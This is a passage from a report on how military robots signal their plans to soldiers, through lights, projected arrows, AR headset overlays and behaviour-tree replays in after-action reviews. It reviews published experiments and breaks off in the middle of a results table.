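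When people misunderstand a robot's turn signal, they and the robot can end up blocking each other. In *Unclogging Our Arteries*, Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) had people walk down a test corridor towards a robot that signalled when they were 4 metres away and changed lanes at 2.75 metres. It always moved to its left, against the local habit of passing on the right, so people had to understand the signal to avoid it. All 11 people who saw a blinking turn light came within a metre of the robot, compared with eight of the 16 who saw an animated head turn in the direction of travel.

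People understand a robot's lights much better after a little experience with them. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes an earlier test in which turn lights led to conflicts 90% of the time. Conflicts fell to 20% when the robot made a turn with its signal on beforehand, at the far end of the corridor, even though nobody explained the light. An army can teach its own squad a code of signals in minutes, so what people guess without training matters most for neighbouring units, casualties and civilians.

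### Arrows on the ground

A projector can show the robot's next few moves where people are already looking. It can display the shape of the path, the destination and the obstacles the robot has detected. *Hey Robot, Which Way Are You Going?* (Hetherington, Croft and Van der Loos, 2021) found that people generally considered projected arrows more acceptable than flashing lights, but this measures preference rather than understanding. Other studies recorded behaviour. *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (Han, Parrillo and colleagues, 2021) reviews one in which Watanabe and colleagues tested a robotic wheelchair in a hallway. When the wheelchair projected its path, people walking nearby moved towards the wall earlier and chose not to stop.

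Han and colleagues built a projector system for an indoor robot. Their software takes the route from the robot's planner and draws arrows at evenly spaced points along it. In their experiment, people who had not been with the robot during its task had to work out where obstacles had forced it to detour. They were right 93.7% of the time with projected arrows and spheres marking the obstacles, and 83.2% of the time with spoken descriptions. The squad's unexplained detour poses a similar problem, although the robot would still project a sphere onto a puddle it had wrongly classified as deep water.

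The projected area was only about 55 by 98 centimetres. A robot moving at one metre per second crosses that in less than a second, so the arrows give little warning. Aiming a projector further ahead would cover more ground but make the projection dimmer. The arrows also come from the long-range plan, which the short-range planner may not always follow.

### Rough ground and daylight

None of these experiments took place on open ground, where a robot is less free to choose an expressive path. *Autonomous Off-road Navigation over Extreme Terrains with Perceptually-challenging Conditions* (2021) lists steep slopes, rocks, overhangs, pits and narrow passages among the hazards such robots face. If rocks forced the robot in the two-gap example to a point 8 metres forward and 3 metres to the left before it could turn right, then by the formula the soldier would give the right-hand gap a probability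 of only 9%.

A soldier who can see the rocks would allow for them, but if the obstacle is soft soil, the soldier may see only a robot turning towards the wrong gap. The formula works when the observer and the robot agree on which ground is hard to cross, and off-road they often have different information. The robot's planner could estimate how misleading a forced turn will look and switch on a light or send a message when the estimate is high.

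How clearly a robot's motion conveys its intent also depends on where the observer is. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, point out that planners for legible motion had assumed an observer who sees everything. A swing to the right is easy to see from behind the robot, but a soldier off to the right would mostly see the robot coming closer. With six soldiers spread around a field, a path that is clear to one may be ambiguous to another.

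Daylight is a harder limit for projections. Han and colleagues chose a 3,800-lumen projector so that people could read the arrows indoors with the lights on. If all that light falls on the projected area, it adds about 7,000 lux, so the arrows stand out strongly against typical office lighting of around 500 lux. In direct sunlight of around 100,000 lux, they would be at most 7% brighter than the ground beside them. Furrows and grass would also break up their shape. The projector draws about 260 watts, which a supply robot could otherwise use for driving.

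### Signals that an enemy can also read

Projections and lights work better at night, but they also reveal the robot and anyone near it to an enemy. Infrared signals are invisible to the naked eye, but not to someone with night-vision equipment. Spoken messages can also be overheard. Speech at 65 decibels one metre away falls to about 35 decibels at 32 metres over open ground, which a person could still hear on a quiet night. The motor and tracks may already be louder than that, but a voice announcing a left turn also reveals where the robot is going.

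Legible movement has the same drawback, though less obviously. An enemy drone operator watching the robot swing wide would, like the soldier, be 85% sure which gap it was heading for after 5 metres. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the mathematics of legibility to deception, which a robot could use to feint. If the robot deliberately started towards the left-hand gap, as the rocks forced it to do earlier, the formula would again give its true goal a probability of only 9%, and the feint would mislead the squad as well as the enemy.

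Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, developed planning methods that make a robot's goal clear to friends and obscure to enemies. The robot has to know what each group can observe and already knows. The evidence that the methods work comes from standard planning problems, not trials with people. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) compares the task to that of a footballer who feints to fool an opponent while signalling to a teammate, and warns that a robot may have to be less clear to its friends to hide its goal from its enemies.

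The squad can agree on a code that an enemy would not know. For example, a short pause before setting off could mean the right-hand gap today and the left-hand gap tomorrow. An enemy who sees the pause learns little from it, while a soldier who remembers the code knows the robot's goal before it moves. But a tired soldier might forget the code or mistake an ordinary delay for the signal. An earpiece, a worn screen or a path drawn in a headset would avoid that confusion without lighting up the ground, but the robot would need to send the information by radio, which an enemy may be able to detect.

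## Overlays that draw the robot's plans on the scene

An augmented-reality (AR) headset can draw a robot's path on the ground so that only the wearer sees it. Some headsets, such as Microsoft's HoloLens 2 and the Magic Leap 2, have transparent lenses that add graphics to the wearer's direct view. Others, such as the Meta Quest 3, cover the eyes and show live video from front cameras with the graphics drawn over it. With either type, a soldier can see the route on the grass instead of matching a line on a map to the field. But the overlay seems to mark an exact strip of ground, so it has to be in the right place.

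### From the robot's map to the wearer's view

The robot and the headset each build a map while tracking their own position in it. Each map has its own starting point and its own "straight ahead", so the same tree has different coordinates in the two maps. Drawing the robot's path in the headset takes five steps:

1. The robot tracks its position with lidar and motion sensors, and the headset does the same with cameras and motion sensors.
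2. Both devices observe something they can recognise, such as a printed marker.
3. Software compares the two observations to work out how far one map is shifted and turned relative to the other.
4. It converts each point of the planned path from the robot's map to the headset's map.
5. The headset calculates where each point should appear, given where the wearer is standing and looking, and redraws the path as the wearer moves.

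Fronk, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *fARfetch*, describe an AR system for directing a four-legged robot outdoors. In simplified notation, their formula for the third step is:

T = H × R⁻¹

H is the marker's position and orientation as measured by the headset, and R is the same measurement by the robot. R⁻¹ converts a point on the robot's map into a position relative to the marker, and H converts that position into a point on the headset's map. On flat ground, the result is a turn through an angle φ followed by a shift of (a, b):

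x′ = x cos φ − y sin φ + a

y′ = x sin φ + y cos φ + b

Suppose the marker is at (4, 0) on the robot's map and (1, 2) on the headset's, and its orientation shows that φ is 90 degrees. The shift is then (1, −2). A waypoint at (10, 3) on the robot's map becomes (−2, 8) on the headset's, and it is 6.7 metres from the marker on both maps. The reverse conversion lets the wearer point at a place on the ground and send the robot there.

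A squad can't carry a printed marker to every new position, but it can also use the shape of its surroundings as a reference. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) used a marker for a rough alignment, then kept adjusting it to shrink the gaps between the robot's lidar points and surfaces the headset had scanned. *STARC* (2025) describes a system for emergency crews in which a responder carries a lidar by hand or on a helmet. The system matches the lidar's scans to the robot's map, so it can show the responder people the robot has found behind a wall.

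### A two-degree error

If the estimated angle between the maps is slightly wrong, the overlay shifts sideways by the distance multiplied by the tangent of the error. For an error of 2 degrees at 30 metres:

30 × tan 2° = 1.05 metres

The same error shifts a point by 17 centimetres at 5 metres and by 3.5 metres at 100 metres. A one-metre shift hardly matters if the leader only wants to know which side of a wood the robot will take, but in a 2-metre-wide lane cleared through a minefield, it would make a line that should run down the middle appear along the edge.

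When the error comes from measuring the marker, it grows with the point's distance from the marker, not from the wearer. A waypoint 30 metres from the marker will therefore appear a metre out of place even to a soldier standing next to it.

Observing two markers that are far apart gives a better estimate of the angle. If the markers are 10 metres apart and the software misplaces one of them by 5 centimetres sideways, the angle is wrong by about 0.3 degrees, which shifts a point 30 metres away by only 15 centimetres. But the headset and the robot also accumulate small tracking errors as they move, so an alignment accurate at the start of a patrol may not stay accurate.

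Alignment errors can change how people judge the robot as well as where they see the graphics. *SHARE* (2026) describes a study in which a person wearing a headset called a robot to one spot after another in a 4-metre square. The robot's movements seemed less predictable when the positions didn't match.

### What it senses, what it plans and why

An overlay can show what the robot has sensed, what it plans to do or why it chose that plan. Suppose the squad's robot is about to leave the road because it has mistaken a puddle for deep water.

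| Subject of the overlay | What the headset draws | What the leader can check |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot senses | A box round the puddle, labelled "deep water" | Whether the water is deep |
| What it plans | A line leaving the road and going round the wood | Whether the route is safe and clear of people |
| Why it chose the plan | Both routes with their costs, and the puddle marked as the cause of the difference | Whether correcting the label would change the route |

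The path alone would show the leader the detour early, but not the mistake that caused it. The box would show the mistake, but the leader would have to guess that it caused the detour.

An overlay can also show what the robot cannot sense. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) tested several ways to show the limits of a robot's field of view. People judged those limits most accurately when the marks were in the work area, but they took longer to interpret those marks. For a squad, an overlay might shade the ground where the robot would not detect a soldier lying down.

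### The Army Research Laboratory's headsets

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory have worked on overlays like these since at least 2018. Their paper *Come See This! Augmented Reality to Enable Human-Robot Cooperative Search* (Reardon, Lee and Fink, 2018) describes a robot that searched for targets alongside a person. When the robot found one, it shared the result and displayed directions in the person's headset. The system worked in a place with no tracking equipment installed, but the paper only demonstrates it and does not compare it with another display.

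A year later, *Enabling Intuitive Human-Robot Teaming Using Augmented Reality and Gesture Control* (Gregory, Reardon and colleagues, 2019) added a glove that recognises commands. The wearer makes a fist for half a second, feels a vibration and then gives a hand signal. Pointing with one, two or three fingers sends the robot to a goal 2, 4.5 or 7 metres away in the direction the wearer is looking. Other gestures tell it to explore an area, stop or return. The headset displays the received command as text, the goal as a disc and the planned path as a line. A blue box marks the robot's position, even when the robot is behind a wall.

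The researchers tried the system on a dirty subway platform, in a cluttered office basement and on an upper office floor. In each place, they asked six first-time users to map the area with the robot as quickly as possible, and all of them got it to build a map. The pilot study had no comparison condition, so it showed that beginners could use the system but not that the headset made them faster or better informed.

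It also revealed problems that a laboratory might have hidden. The robot and headset overheated in the subway, and the researchers had to switch to a spare headset. The headset added slow-moving passers-by to its map as if they were fixed objects. People found it hard to choose a goal behind a wall because they couldn't see the ground there. Taking several alignment measurements at the start improved the mapping considerably, as expected from the geometry of the two markers.

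When the robot explored on its own, it scored each possible destination by the information it expected to gain minus the effort of getting there. Suppose a nearby doorway scores 40 − 15 = 25 and a distant corridor scores 60 − 50 = 10. The robot goes to the doorway, although it expects to learn more from the corridor. An overlay of the goal and path shows this choice, and adding the two scores at their locations would also show why the robot made it.

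The U.S. Army's *Army robo-teammate can detect, share 3-D changes in real-time* (2020) describes the laboratory's next system, a robot that compared its current lidar readings with earlier ones as it patrolled and immediately displayed any differences in a teammate's glasses. The system is meant to detect threats ranging from hidden soldiers to roadside bombs. The researchers tested two robots that were identical except for their lidars, and found that people could interpret even the changes detected by the lower-resolution sensor. This comparison helps an army choose a lidar but doesn't show whether a headset is better than a tablet.

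A lidar can detect that a heap of rubble has grown, but not whether a wall collapsed or someone buried a bomb. Wind-blown branches and parked cars also register as changes, so the wearer may have many to sort through. *Designing a mixed reality interface for autonomous robot-based change detection* (Reardon, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) therefore presents a display that groups the changes and lets people interact with them. In *Factors affecting human understanding of augmented reality visualization of changes* (2022), Reardon, Gregory and colleagues draw on several user studies of what helps people understand these displays. They expect robots to be better at detecting changes and people to remain better at judging what those changes mean for the mission.

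### AugRE and HORUS

Researchers have also designed headset displays for whole teams of robots. *Augmented Reality User Interface for Command, Control, and Supervision* (Regal, Suarez and colleagues, 2024) extends AugRE, a system for locating and communicating with more than 50 robots and people. The first robot to join creates a digital anchor, which is a record of the shapes and features at one spot. Robots and people who join later recognise that spot and report their positions relative to it, so the system doesn't need a printed marker.

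AugRE shows each robot in the HoloLens 2 as a labelled military symbol. The wearer can tap the label in the air to see the robot's battery level, its distance, whether it is driving itself and who is controlling it. The wearer can also open the robot's camera feed or display its planned and past paths. If one anchor has known map coordinates, AugRE can place the whole team on ATAK, the mission map, without a satellite receiver on any robot.

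In an outdoor demonstration, three people and two UGVs searched an area of about 200 by 400 metres for a blue barrel. When a robot found it, everyone received a photograph and a marker showing the barrel's location. The supervisor then drove that robot remotely, from about 200 metres away, to inspect the barrel. The demonstration had no control group, and the researchers left the effects on collaboration and trust for later studies. UT Nuclear Robotics' *Augmented Robot Environment* also reports a separate test in which the software could handle 50 robotic clients with little loss of performance, but this doesn't mean that one person could understand 50 labels.

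Other designs put the robots on a miniature map that floats in front of the wearer. In Chen, Sun and colleagues' *A 3D Mixed Reality Interface for Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), the map shows robots that are out of the wearer's sight, and the wearer can move them by dragging and dropping. Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto's *HORUS* (2025) shows each robot's status, camera view, lidar readings and path on a miniature map for the Quest 3, and turns lidar points red when an obstacle is within half a metre. Because the map isn't tied to the wearer's surroundings, it needs no alignment with them and can show robots in another building. But the wearer has to relate the miniature to the real place, as with a tablet.

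Adekoya and colleagues tested HORUS with 20 people, who each used two robots to find five hidden tags in offices and laboratories. Half used HORUS, and the others drove the robots by hand using a camera view in the headset.

| Average result | HORUS | Driving by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 18 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Time to complete the mission | 8 min 42 s | 11 min 17 s |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 82.3 | 68.5 |
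| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.43 | 2.48 |
| Frustration (1 to 5) | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The differences in mission time, usability and frustration were significant. HORUS saved about two and a half minutes per mission, so a user would recover the extra training time after five missions. But only the HORUS group could give the robots a destination and let them drive there, so the time saved may have come from the robots' autonomy rather than the overlays. The researchers could have separated the two effects by giving a third group the same autonomy with an ordinary screen.

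### Headsets against ordinary screens

Earlier experiments compared overlays with other displays or with none. In *Negotiation-based Human-Robot Collaboration via Augmented Reality* (2019), people worked on a jigsaw puzzle and opened a door for three delivery robots. The team finished sooner with AR than with a two-dimensional display of the robots (p = 0.011). In *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021), 18 people fetched objects while sharing a space with a robot. When a headset showed the robot and its intended movement through walls, their average rating of the collision risk fell from 4.1 to 2.3 on a seven-point scale. This shows that they felt safer, but not that they had fewer near misses.

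Fronk and colleagues had 13 people stand 30.5 metres from a walled-off inspection area and direct a robot to two traffic cones, one on each side of the wall. The robot also had to avoid taped-off hazards that its sensors might miss. Labels in the headset marked the cones and hazards in the real scene and on a miniature map. For comparison, everyone did the task again with the same navigation software and a two-dimensional laptop map that marked the same cones and hazards.

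The average time was 101 seconds with the headset and 168 with the laptop (p = 0.001), a reduction of 40%. Fronk and colleagues call this 66% faster, which is correct as a ratio of speeds but could be mistaken for a 66% cut in time. Ratings of mental demand were 43% lower with the headset. Hardly anyone sent the robot into a hazard with either display, so the experiment couldn't show whether one was safer. The time saved may reflect how easily people could give orders rather than how well they understood the robot, because pointing at a cone is quicker than placing points on a map.

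The average performance rating was 57% higher with the laptop, which the researchers take to mean that people felt they had performed better with it. But on the usual NASA-TLX form, this item runs from "perfect" to "failure", so unless the researchers reversed the scale, the higher rating would mean that people felt they had done worse.

Qu and colleagues tested understanding more directly. A four-legged robot searched a room of about 9 by 7 metres, full of tables and boxes, for places where a rescuer was needed. Thirty people followed it, 15 guided by a see-through headset and 15 by a map on a phone. A researcher steered the robot along a fixed route so that everyone saw the same events. Both displays showed the robot's position, the next 4.5 metres of its path, its search progress and the person's own route. The headset overlaid this information on the wearer's view of the room and repeated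 it on a small map in the corner.

The researchers used SAGAT, pausing the task three times to ask participants about the robot and the surroundings. Just before the pauses, a remote-controlled car crossed the participant's path, an overhead obstacle appeared, and a stranger walked in looking at a phone. The researchers also tracked participants' eye movements.

| | Headset | Phone |
|---|---|---|
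| Knew where the robot was at the first pause | 13 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Share of viewing time on the map or phone | 35.0% | 64.7% |
| Share on graphics drawn on the room | 28.3% | None |
| Share on the real room | 29.8% | 29.4% |

The headset helped people locate the robot, but it didn't help them understand what the robot was doing, predict where it would go, or notice the car, the obstacle or the stranger. The headset group looked at the map much less than the other group looked at the phone, but they used the time saved to look at the graphics rather than the room. They didn't seem aware of this, since they were, if anything, more confident than the phone group of noticing unexpected changes (p = 0.09).

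The benefit for locating the robot is fairly uncertain. Qu and colleagues asked three questions about the robot's position or direction and tested each separately. Only the question at the first pause showed a significant difference (p = 0.02), which would narrowly miss the usual threshold after correcting for three tests. The second question was easy, and at the third pause people could hear the robot nearby. The phone group also wore the headset for eye tracking, which narrowed their view of the room. They might have noticed more with only a phone, so the comparison may favour AR.

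Prediction probably did not improve because two of the three prediction questions asked which part of the room the robot would go to next, while the arrows showed only the next 4.5 metres of its path. Neither display gave the robot's reasons. For a squad's robot, adding the final destination might help more than drawing the next few metres more vividly.

### Clutter and hidden hazards

The eye-tracking results suggest that overlays should show less. Qu and colleagues propose replacing the continuous line on the floor with signs at a few important turns, so that people can look elsewhere between them. Gregory and colleagues recommend letting users adjust the opacity and how much information is shown, and HORUS lets them turn off each sensor layer separately. But a soldier under fire has no time to change settings. *Learning Visualization Policies of Augmented Reality for Human-Robot Collaboration*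 (2022) describes software that learns what to display and when. People rated their experience with it better than with existing displays, although this doesn't prove that they noticed more of their surroundings.

Boateng and Zhang, in *Virtual shadow rendering for maintaining situation awareness in proximal human-robot teaming*, propose using AR only to enhance natural features of the scene, such as shadows, rather than adding new objects. This might be less distracting, but a shadow can carry less information than a label, and a soldier could mistake a virtual shadow for a real one.

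Graphics can also cover the thing a person needs to see. *ARTOO-DARTU* (2026), a system for warehouses, makes the robot's location marker and thought bubble fully transparent when they overlap a real object or text that people need to see. The paper reports that showing the robot information with this protection improved efficiency and user experience. The method depends on software recognising what is behind the graphics, which is easier for a labelled box than for a tripwire in grass. Keeping the centre of the view clear while someone is walking would be a cruder but more reliable safeguard.

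Overlays also can't mark a hazard that the robot has failed to detect. If the headset puts red boxes round most mines, soldiers may assume that unmarked ground is safe. The display could shade the ground that the robot hasn't searched, but this wouldn't reveal a mine that it missed in the ground it had searched.

Making graphics easier to read can make these problems worse. A bright, enlarged label is easy to find at 30 metres, but it also draws attention away from everything around it. In *fARfetch*, an AI model analyses images of the scene and adjusts the colour, size and angle of the labels. All 13 participants agreed that the colours were legible, but the study did not compare them with unadjusted labels. The model ran on a remote service, so a squad without a good data link would need a model that runs on its own equipment.

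### Narrow views, lag and false precision

A headset can draw graphics only within its display area, so it can't draw a marker on a robot behind the wearer. Qu and colleagues put an icon and an arrow at the edge of the display to point towards the robot. The headset may also block part of the wearer's natural view. The Magic Leap 2 leaves about 108 degrees clear, measured diagonally, which is much less than a person normally sees. A soldier watching for movement at the edge of a field may therefore lose more from wearing the headset than they gain from seeing the robot's path.

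HoloLens users can't tap a label more than 5 metres away, so AugRE draws the labels of distant robots at half size, 4.5 metres from the wearer and in line with the robot's true position. The label shows the right direction, but it can appear in front of a building that the robot is behind. The wearer has to open the menu to see how far away the robot is.

Delays also put graphics in the wrong place. If a soldier turns their head at 100 degrees per second and the headset draws the scene 50 milliseconds late, the overlay is 5 degrees off, or 2.6 metres at a distance of 30 metres. Headsets can reduce this error by predicting head movement, but delays in the robot's messages need a different solution. With a report every five seconds, a robot moving at one metre per second can be 5 metres from its marker before the next report arrives. The headset could estimate the robot's current position from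 its last reported speed and planned path, and fade the marker as the estimate gets older. If the link fails, the marker should show when the robot last reported instead of continuing along a path the robot may have left.

Even with perfect timing, a thin bright line looks more exact than it is, because the robot's position, the alignment and the plan may each be slightly wrong. Designers could instead draw a band as wide as the likely error. An alignment error of up to 2 degrees either way would make the band about 35 centimetres wide at 5 metres and 2.1 metres wide at 30 metres, before adding any error in the robot's position or plan. A soldier who sees that the band is wider than the cleared lane knows not to follow it through the mines.

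## Replays of the robot's decisions

A replay helps the crew work out after a mission why the robot acted as it did, such as why it left the road. It reconstructs the mission and shows the robot's actions together with its recorded internal state. An overlay helps a soldier only during the mission, when there may be no time to look at it, whereas the crew can stop to study a replay afterwards. A replay can show only what the robot saved, so designers have to decide before the mission what the robot will record.

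### What a robot can't contribute to a review

After-action reviews (AARs) depend on people's accounts of what they did. A soldier who led the squad the long way round a wood might say that the water on the road looked deep, then admit to not testing it with a stick.

A robot usually can't give such an account, partly because it communicates poorly. Its control software also often keeps only the latest estimates, so by the time the robot reaches the supply point, its estimate of the water's depth may be gone. And a robot that mistook a puddle for deep water can't report the mistake, because its software never detected it.

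Computer tools for after-action reviews are older than this problem. Dallas and colleagues trace them to systems such as the Dismounted Infantry Virtual After-Action Review System, whose user manual dates from 2004. Such tools replay a simulated exercise from several viewpoints and add statistics and markings. In one study Dallas and colleagues cite, a review tool for underwater mine-hunting helped trainees identify and report objects much more accurately, though their search paths improved only slightly. But human trainees can explain their own decisions when the replay reaches a puzzling moment. GAART, the Army's bird's-eye review tool, covers robots, but mainly through their paths and statistics.

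### What the robot has to record

A log must contain at least five kinds of record to replace the robot's own account of its decisions. The examples below show what each kind might contain if the squad's robot left the road because of a puddle.

| Record | Example | What reviewers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Camera image and lidar scan from just before the turn | Whether there was water on the road |
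| Detections | "Water, 0.6 m deep" | Whether the software judged the depth correctly |
| Mode changes | "Driving" to "replanning" at 10:14:05 | When the robot changed its mind |
| Rejected options | The road, rejected because the depth limit is 0.4 m | How close the decision was |
| Human commands | No new destination | Whether a person caused the turn |

A replay can show the options the robot rejected as well as the ones it carried out. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of how robots can explain themselves, argues for this wider view. It distinguishes explanations limited to what a robot did or will do from those that also cover actions it could have taken and perceptions it disregarded, which may be the cause of an unexpected result.

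Sensor data takes up far more storage than decisions do. The lidar described earlier produces 3.6 million bytes per second, or about 13 gigabytes per hour. A decision log with 20 entries per second, at 200 bytes each, takes up about 14 megabytes per hour. The robot could therefore keep every decision but save only the 30 seconds of lidar data around each mode change. With 20 mode changes per hour, the saved lidar data would take up about 2.2 gigabytes per hour.

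However, if the robot drives past a mine without noticing it, no mode change occurs, so the software discards the data that reviewers most need. Saving one 50-kilobyte photograph per second throughout the mission would give them images to examine and add only 180 megabytes per hour.

All the records also need to use the same clock, since even a small error can make an effect appear to come before its cause. Suppose the robot's log shows it stopping at 10:14:07.2, and the leader's tablet shows a stop command sent at 10:14:07.4. The robot seems to have stopped on its own. But if the tablet's clock is half a second fast, the leader sent the command at 10:14:06.9 and the robot obeyed it.

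*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes reviews that combine the logs of a whole team. The combined record may be more complete than any record available during the mission, when each member had only part of the data. Reviewers can use it to simulate other courses of action and see whether they would have worked better. They can then try to tell whether a problem came from a technical fault, a team member acting outside their role, or a flaw in the plan.

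A complete record can also lead reviewers to judge people unfairly. If an aircraft photographed the dry road at 10:10, reviewers may blame the leader for accepting the detour, even though the photograph never reached the leader's tablet. The log should therefore include what each person's screen showed at the time.

### How a behaviour tree records a choice

Records like these are easier to interpret if the robot's software makes its choices in a way people can follow. A behaviour tree is a branching structure of conditions and actions that determines what a robot does next. According to *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues, 2026), it has become one of the most widely used ways to coordinate a robot's tasks.

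The software regularly sends a signal, called a tick, down from the top of the tree. Each node (a point in the tree) that receives the tick returns a status of success, failure or running. Sequence and fallback nodes both try their branches in order, but a sequence node moves on to the next branch only if the current one succeeds, while a fallback node moves on only if it fails.

The squad's robot might use this tree:

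- **Fallback:** reach the supply point
  - **Sequence:** use the road
    - **Condition:** is the water no deeper than 0.4 m?
    - **Action:** drive along the road
  - **Sequence:** take the detour
    - **Condition:** is the battery at 40% or more?
    - **Action:** drive round the wood
  - **Action:** stop and ask for help

At the puddle, one tick leaves these entries in the log:

| Step | Node | Status | Value |
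|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the water no deeper than 0.4 m? | Failure | 0.6 m |
| 2 | Use the road | Failure | |
| 3 | Is the battery at 40% or more? | Success | 71% |
| 4 | Drive round the wood | Running | |

A reviewer can read the log from the bottom up. The robot drove round the wood because its battery was full enough. It checked the battery for the detour only because "use the road" had failed, after the software estimated the water's depth at 0.6 metres. "Drive along the road" has no entry because it never received a tick.

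In *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, Han, Giger and colleagues (2021) wrote algorithms that trace a tree this way to answer preset questions. For "Why are you doing this?", the software climbs from the current action to the nearest node above it with a different name. Here it would answer that the robot is driving round the wood to take the detour, which gives a purpose but not a cause. For "What went wrong?", it looks for branches that failed before another one succeeded. This answer is more useful here because it would name the depth check.

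*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes software that answers questions of the form "Why A and not B?" The software saves every change in the robot's variables and the status of each node that runs. To answer a question, it rebuilds the situation in which the robot did A, changes one value and works out whether the robot would then have done B. If no single change is enough, it tries two at once, then more.

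Suppose the squad asks why the robot took the detour instead of the road. If the depth had been 0.4 metres, the robot would have taken the road, so the depth is a reason. If the battery level had been 30%, the robot would have stopped and asked for help. The battery level therefore explains why the robot took the detour instead of stopping, but not why it didn't take the road.

Love and colleagues tested the method by changing one starting value in a simulation and checking whether the software could identify it as the cause of the change in behaviour. With randomly generated trees, the behaviour changed in 687 of 1,800 cases, and the software found the cause in all 687. It also found the cause in all 196 cases where behaviour changed in a simulation of a robot leading a memory exercise, which used a 33-node tree.

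For comparison, they gave two language models the full log, the tree and a description of the memory exercise. The models found the altered value in 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions, and sometimes cited variables that didn't exist. Both models were small (14 and 32 billion parameters), so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better.

The perfect score needs some qualification because an answer counted as correct if the true cause appeared anywhere in a list of explanations. In the memory exercise, the list had about ten entries on average and as many as 37. The method also assumes that the same situation always leads to the same result, which isn't true of a robot with noisy sensors and slipping wheels. Love and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone.

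The bigger limit for the squad is that they can trace the decision back only to "0.6 m", a number from perception software outside the tree. Reviewers would still need the camera image to check that number.

The tree's level of detail also matters. If "drive round the wood" is a single action, the log shows that it ran for 18 minutes, but not why the robot paused halfway. Ghzouli and colleagues surveyed 34 robotics practitioners and found no agreement on how finely to divide a task. Practitioners reported that behaviour trees made a robot's logic clearer and helped them discuss it, including with non-technical colleagues. Soldiers may find the trees harder to follow, especially if only a programmer would understand the node names.

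Some of these explanations could reach the crew before the review. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) compared explanations a robot gave after a failure with ones it gave in advance, when a check showed that one of its assumptions was false. People rated the advance explanations more understandable and more timely. If the squad's robot assumed the road was dry and a check showed otherwise, it could warn the crew at the start of the trip and add an entry to the log.

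### Making the robot repeat what it did

A list of statuses can't reveal an error that the robot counted as a success. *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay* (Han, Williams and Yanco, 2022) describes a robot that picked up a torn wood chip because its software had mistaken it for part of a gearbox. Software that looks for failed branches to explain what went wrong would have found none.

Their solution is to have the robot act out the event again. The robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, collects gearbox parts from different tables. A behaviour tree divides the job into separate behaviours, such as picking up a part. The software copies the relevant messages into a database from just before a chosen behaviour starts until it ends. These messages include commands to the wheels, arm, head and gripper, and anything the robot said or projected onto its surroundings.

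For a replay, the software retrieves the messages by time or type and sends them out again on a common clock. The robot repeats its movements while a projector shows what it perceived. In the wood-chip replay, a green patch marks the object the robot was about to grasp, so a person can see that it chose the wrong one. In another replay, the robot drives around an obstacle that is no longer there. Yellow dots mark where its laser detected the obstacle, and purple arrows show the path it took.

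Han and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 665 people tried to work out what had happened in three such events. A combination of movement, projection and speech worked best overall. For the detour, 60% of participants could infer the reason from the projection alone. Physical movement took longer but made the answers about the wood chip more accurate. The results for trust and workload were inconclusive.

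A squad would struggle to use a physical replay outdoors. Repeating a 1,100-metre detour would take another 18 minutes and use more of the battery. The robot also wouldn't follow exactly the same path, because the system resends the original wheel commands without correcting for wheel slip. Even indoors, it ended up a few centimetres from the right place. If the error were 1% of the distance, the squad's robot would finish 11 metres from the right place. An on-screen replay avoids both problems, and the crew can pause it.

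### The Virtual Spectator Interface

Dallas and colleagues built the Virtual Spectator Interface (VSI), an on-screen replay adapted from an earlier system for watching soldiers in a video-game environment. The Automotive Research Center's *After Action Reviews with a Virtual Spectator System for Improving Human-Robot Team* describes the project, which ran from 2023 to June 2024 and involved two Michigan universities and the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center. The researchers expected a review to improve people's situation awareness, which would in turn improve the team's performance.

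The VSI adds three kinds of marking to a replay of the mission:

- **Input overlay:** shows what the person did with the steering wheel, throttle and brake, and when they flagged an object, took control of a robot or handed control back.
- **Autonomy outlines:** draw a coloured line round each robot. Green means that it is driving itself, orange that it is slowing down, red that it has stopped and cyan that a person is driving. Objects also have outlines, green if flagged and red if not.
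- **Road and object highlighting:** colours the road and obstacles near a hazard green, yellow or red according to its level.

Red can therefore mark a stopped robot, a serious hazard or an object without a flag. Leaving an object without a flag was often the right decision, but someone seeing the replay for the first time could think the red outline marks a mistake.

### Two robots and three kinds of review

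The experiment had 66 participants with an average age of about 24, recruited at the two universities. Each supervised two simulated UGVs that drove themselves along separate routes over rough ground. A large monitor showed both robots' camera views, and participants could take control with a steering wheel.

Signs along the routes determined what the robots did at each hazard:

| Hazard level | Sign | What the robot did | What the person should do |
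|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obstacle, such as water or a rock on the road | Continued at the same speed and displayed "OK" | Nothing |
| 2 | Caution | Continued more slowly | Take over to go faster, or leave it alone |
| 3 | Stop | Stopped and asked for help by text and sound | Take over |

The robots also looked for yellow vehicles. When a robot detected an object, it paused for five seconds and decided whether to flag it. The robots sometimes flagged the wrong thing, so participants had to check and correct them. Between these checks, participants counted people, vehicles and other objects in still pictures, which kept them from watching the robots all the time.

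Everyone completed one mission, had a review and then did a second mission on a new map. The simulation paused five times in each mission for SAGAT questions. Each pause included three questions about each robot, for a maximum score of 30.

The reviews covered four events from the participant's own first mission. In one, both robots met a hazard at once, another was a hazard that needed no help, and two involved flagging. The first group watched these events in the VSI, the second watched a plain screen recording, and the third only heard the experimenter describe what they had done. The experimenter also told participants in all three groups what they should have done.

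### What improved

Across all participants, the average performance score rose from 8.7 to 10.4 and the average awareness score from 22 to 24. The table compares the average improvement after each kind of review.

| Average improvement | VSI | Screen recording | Speech only | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
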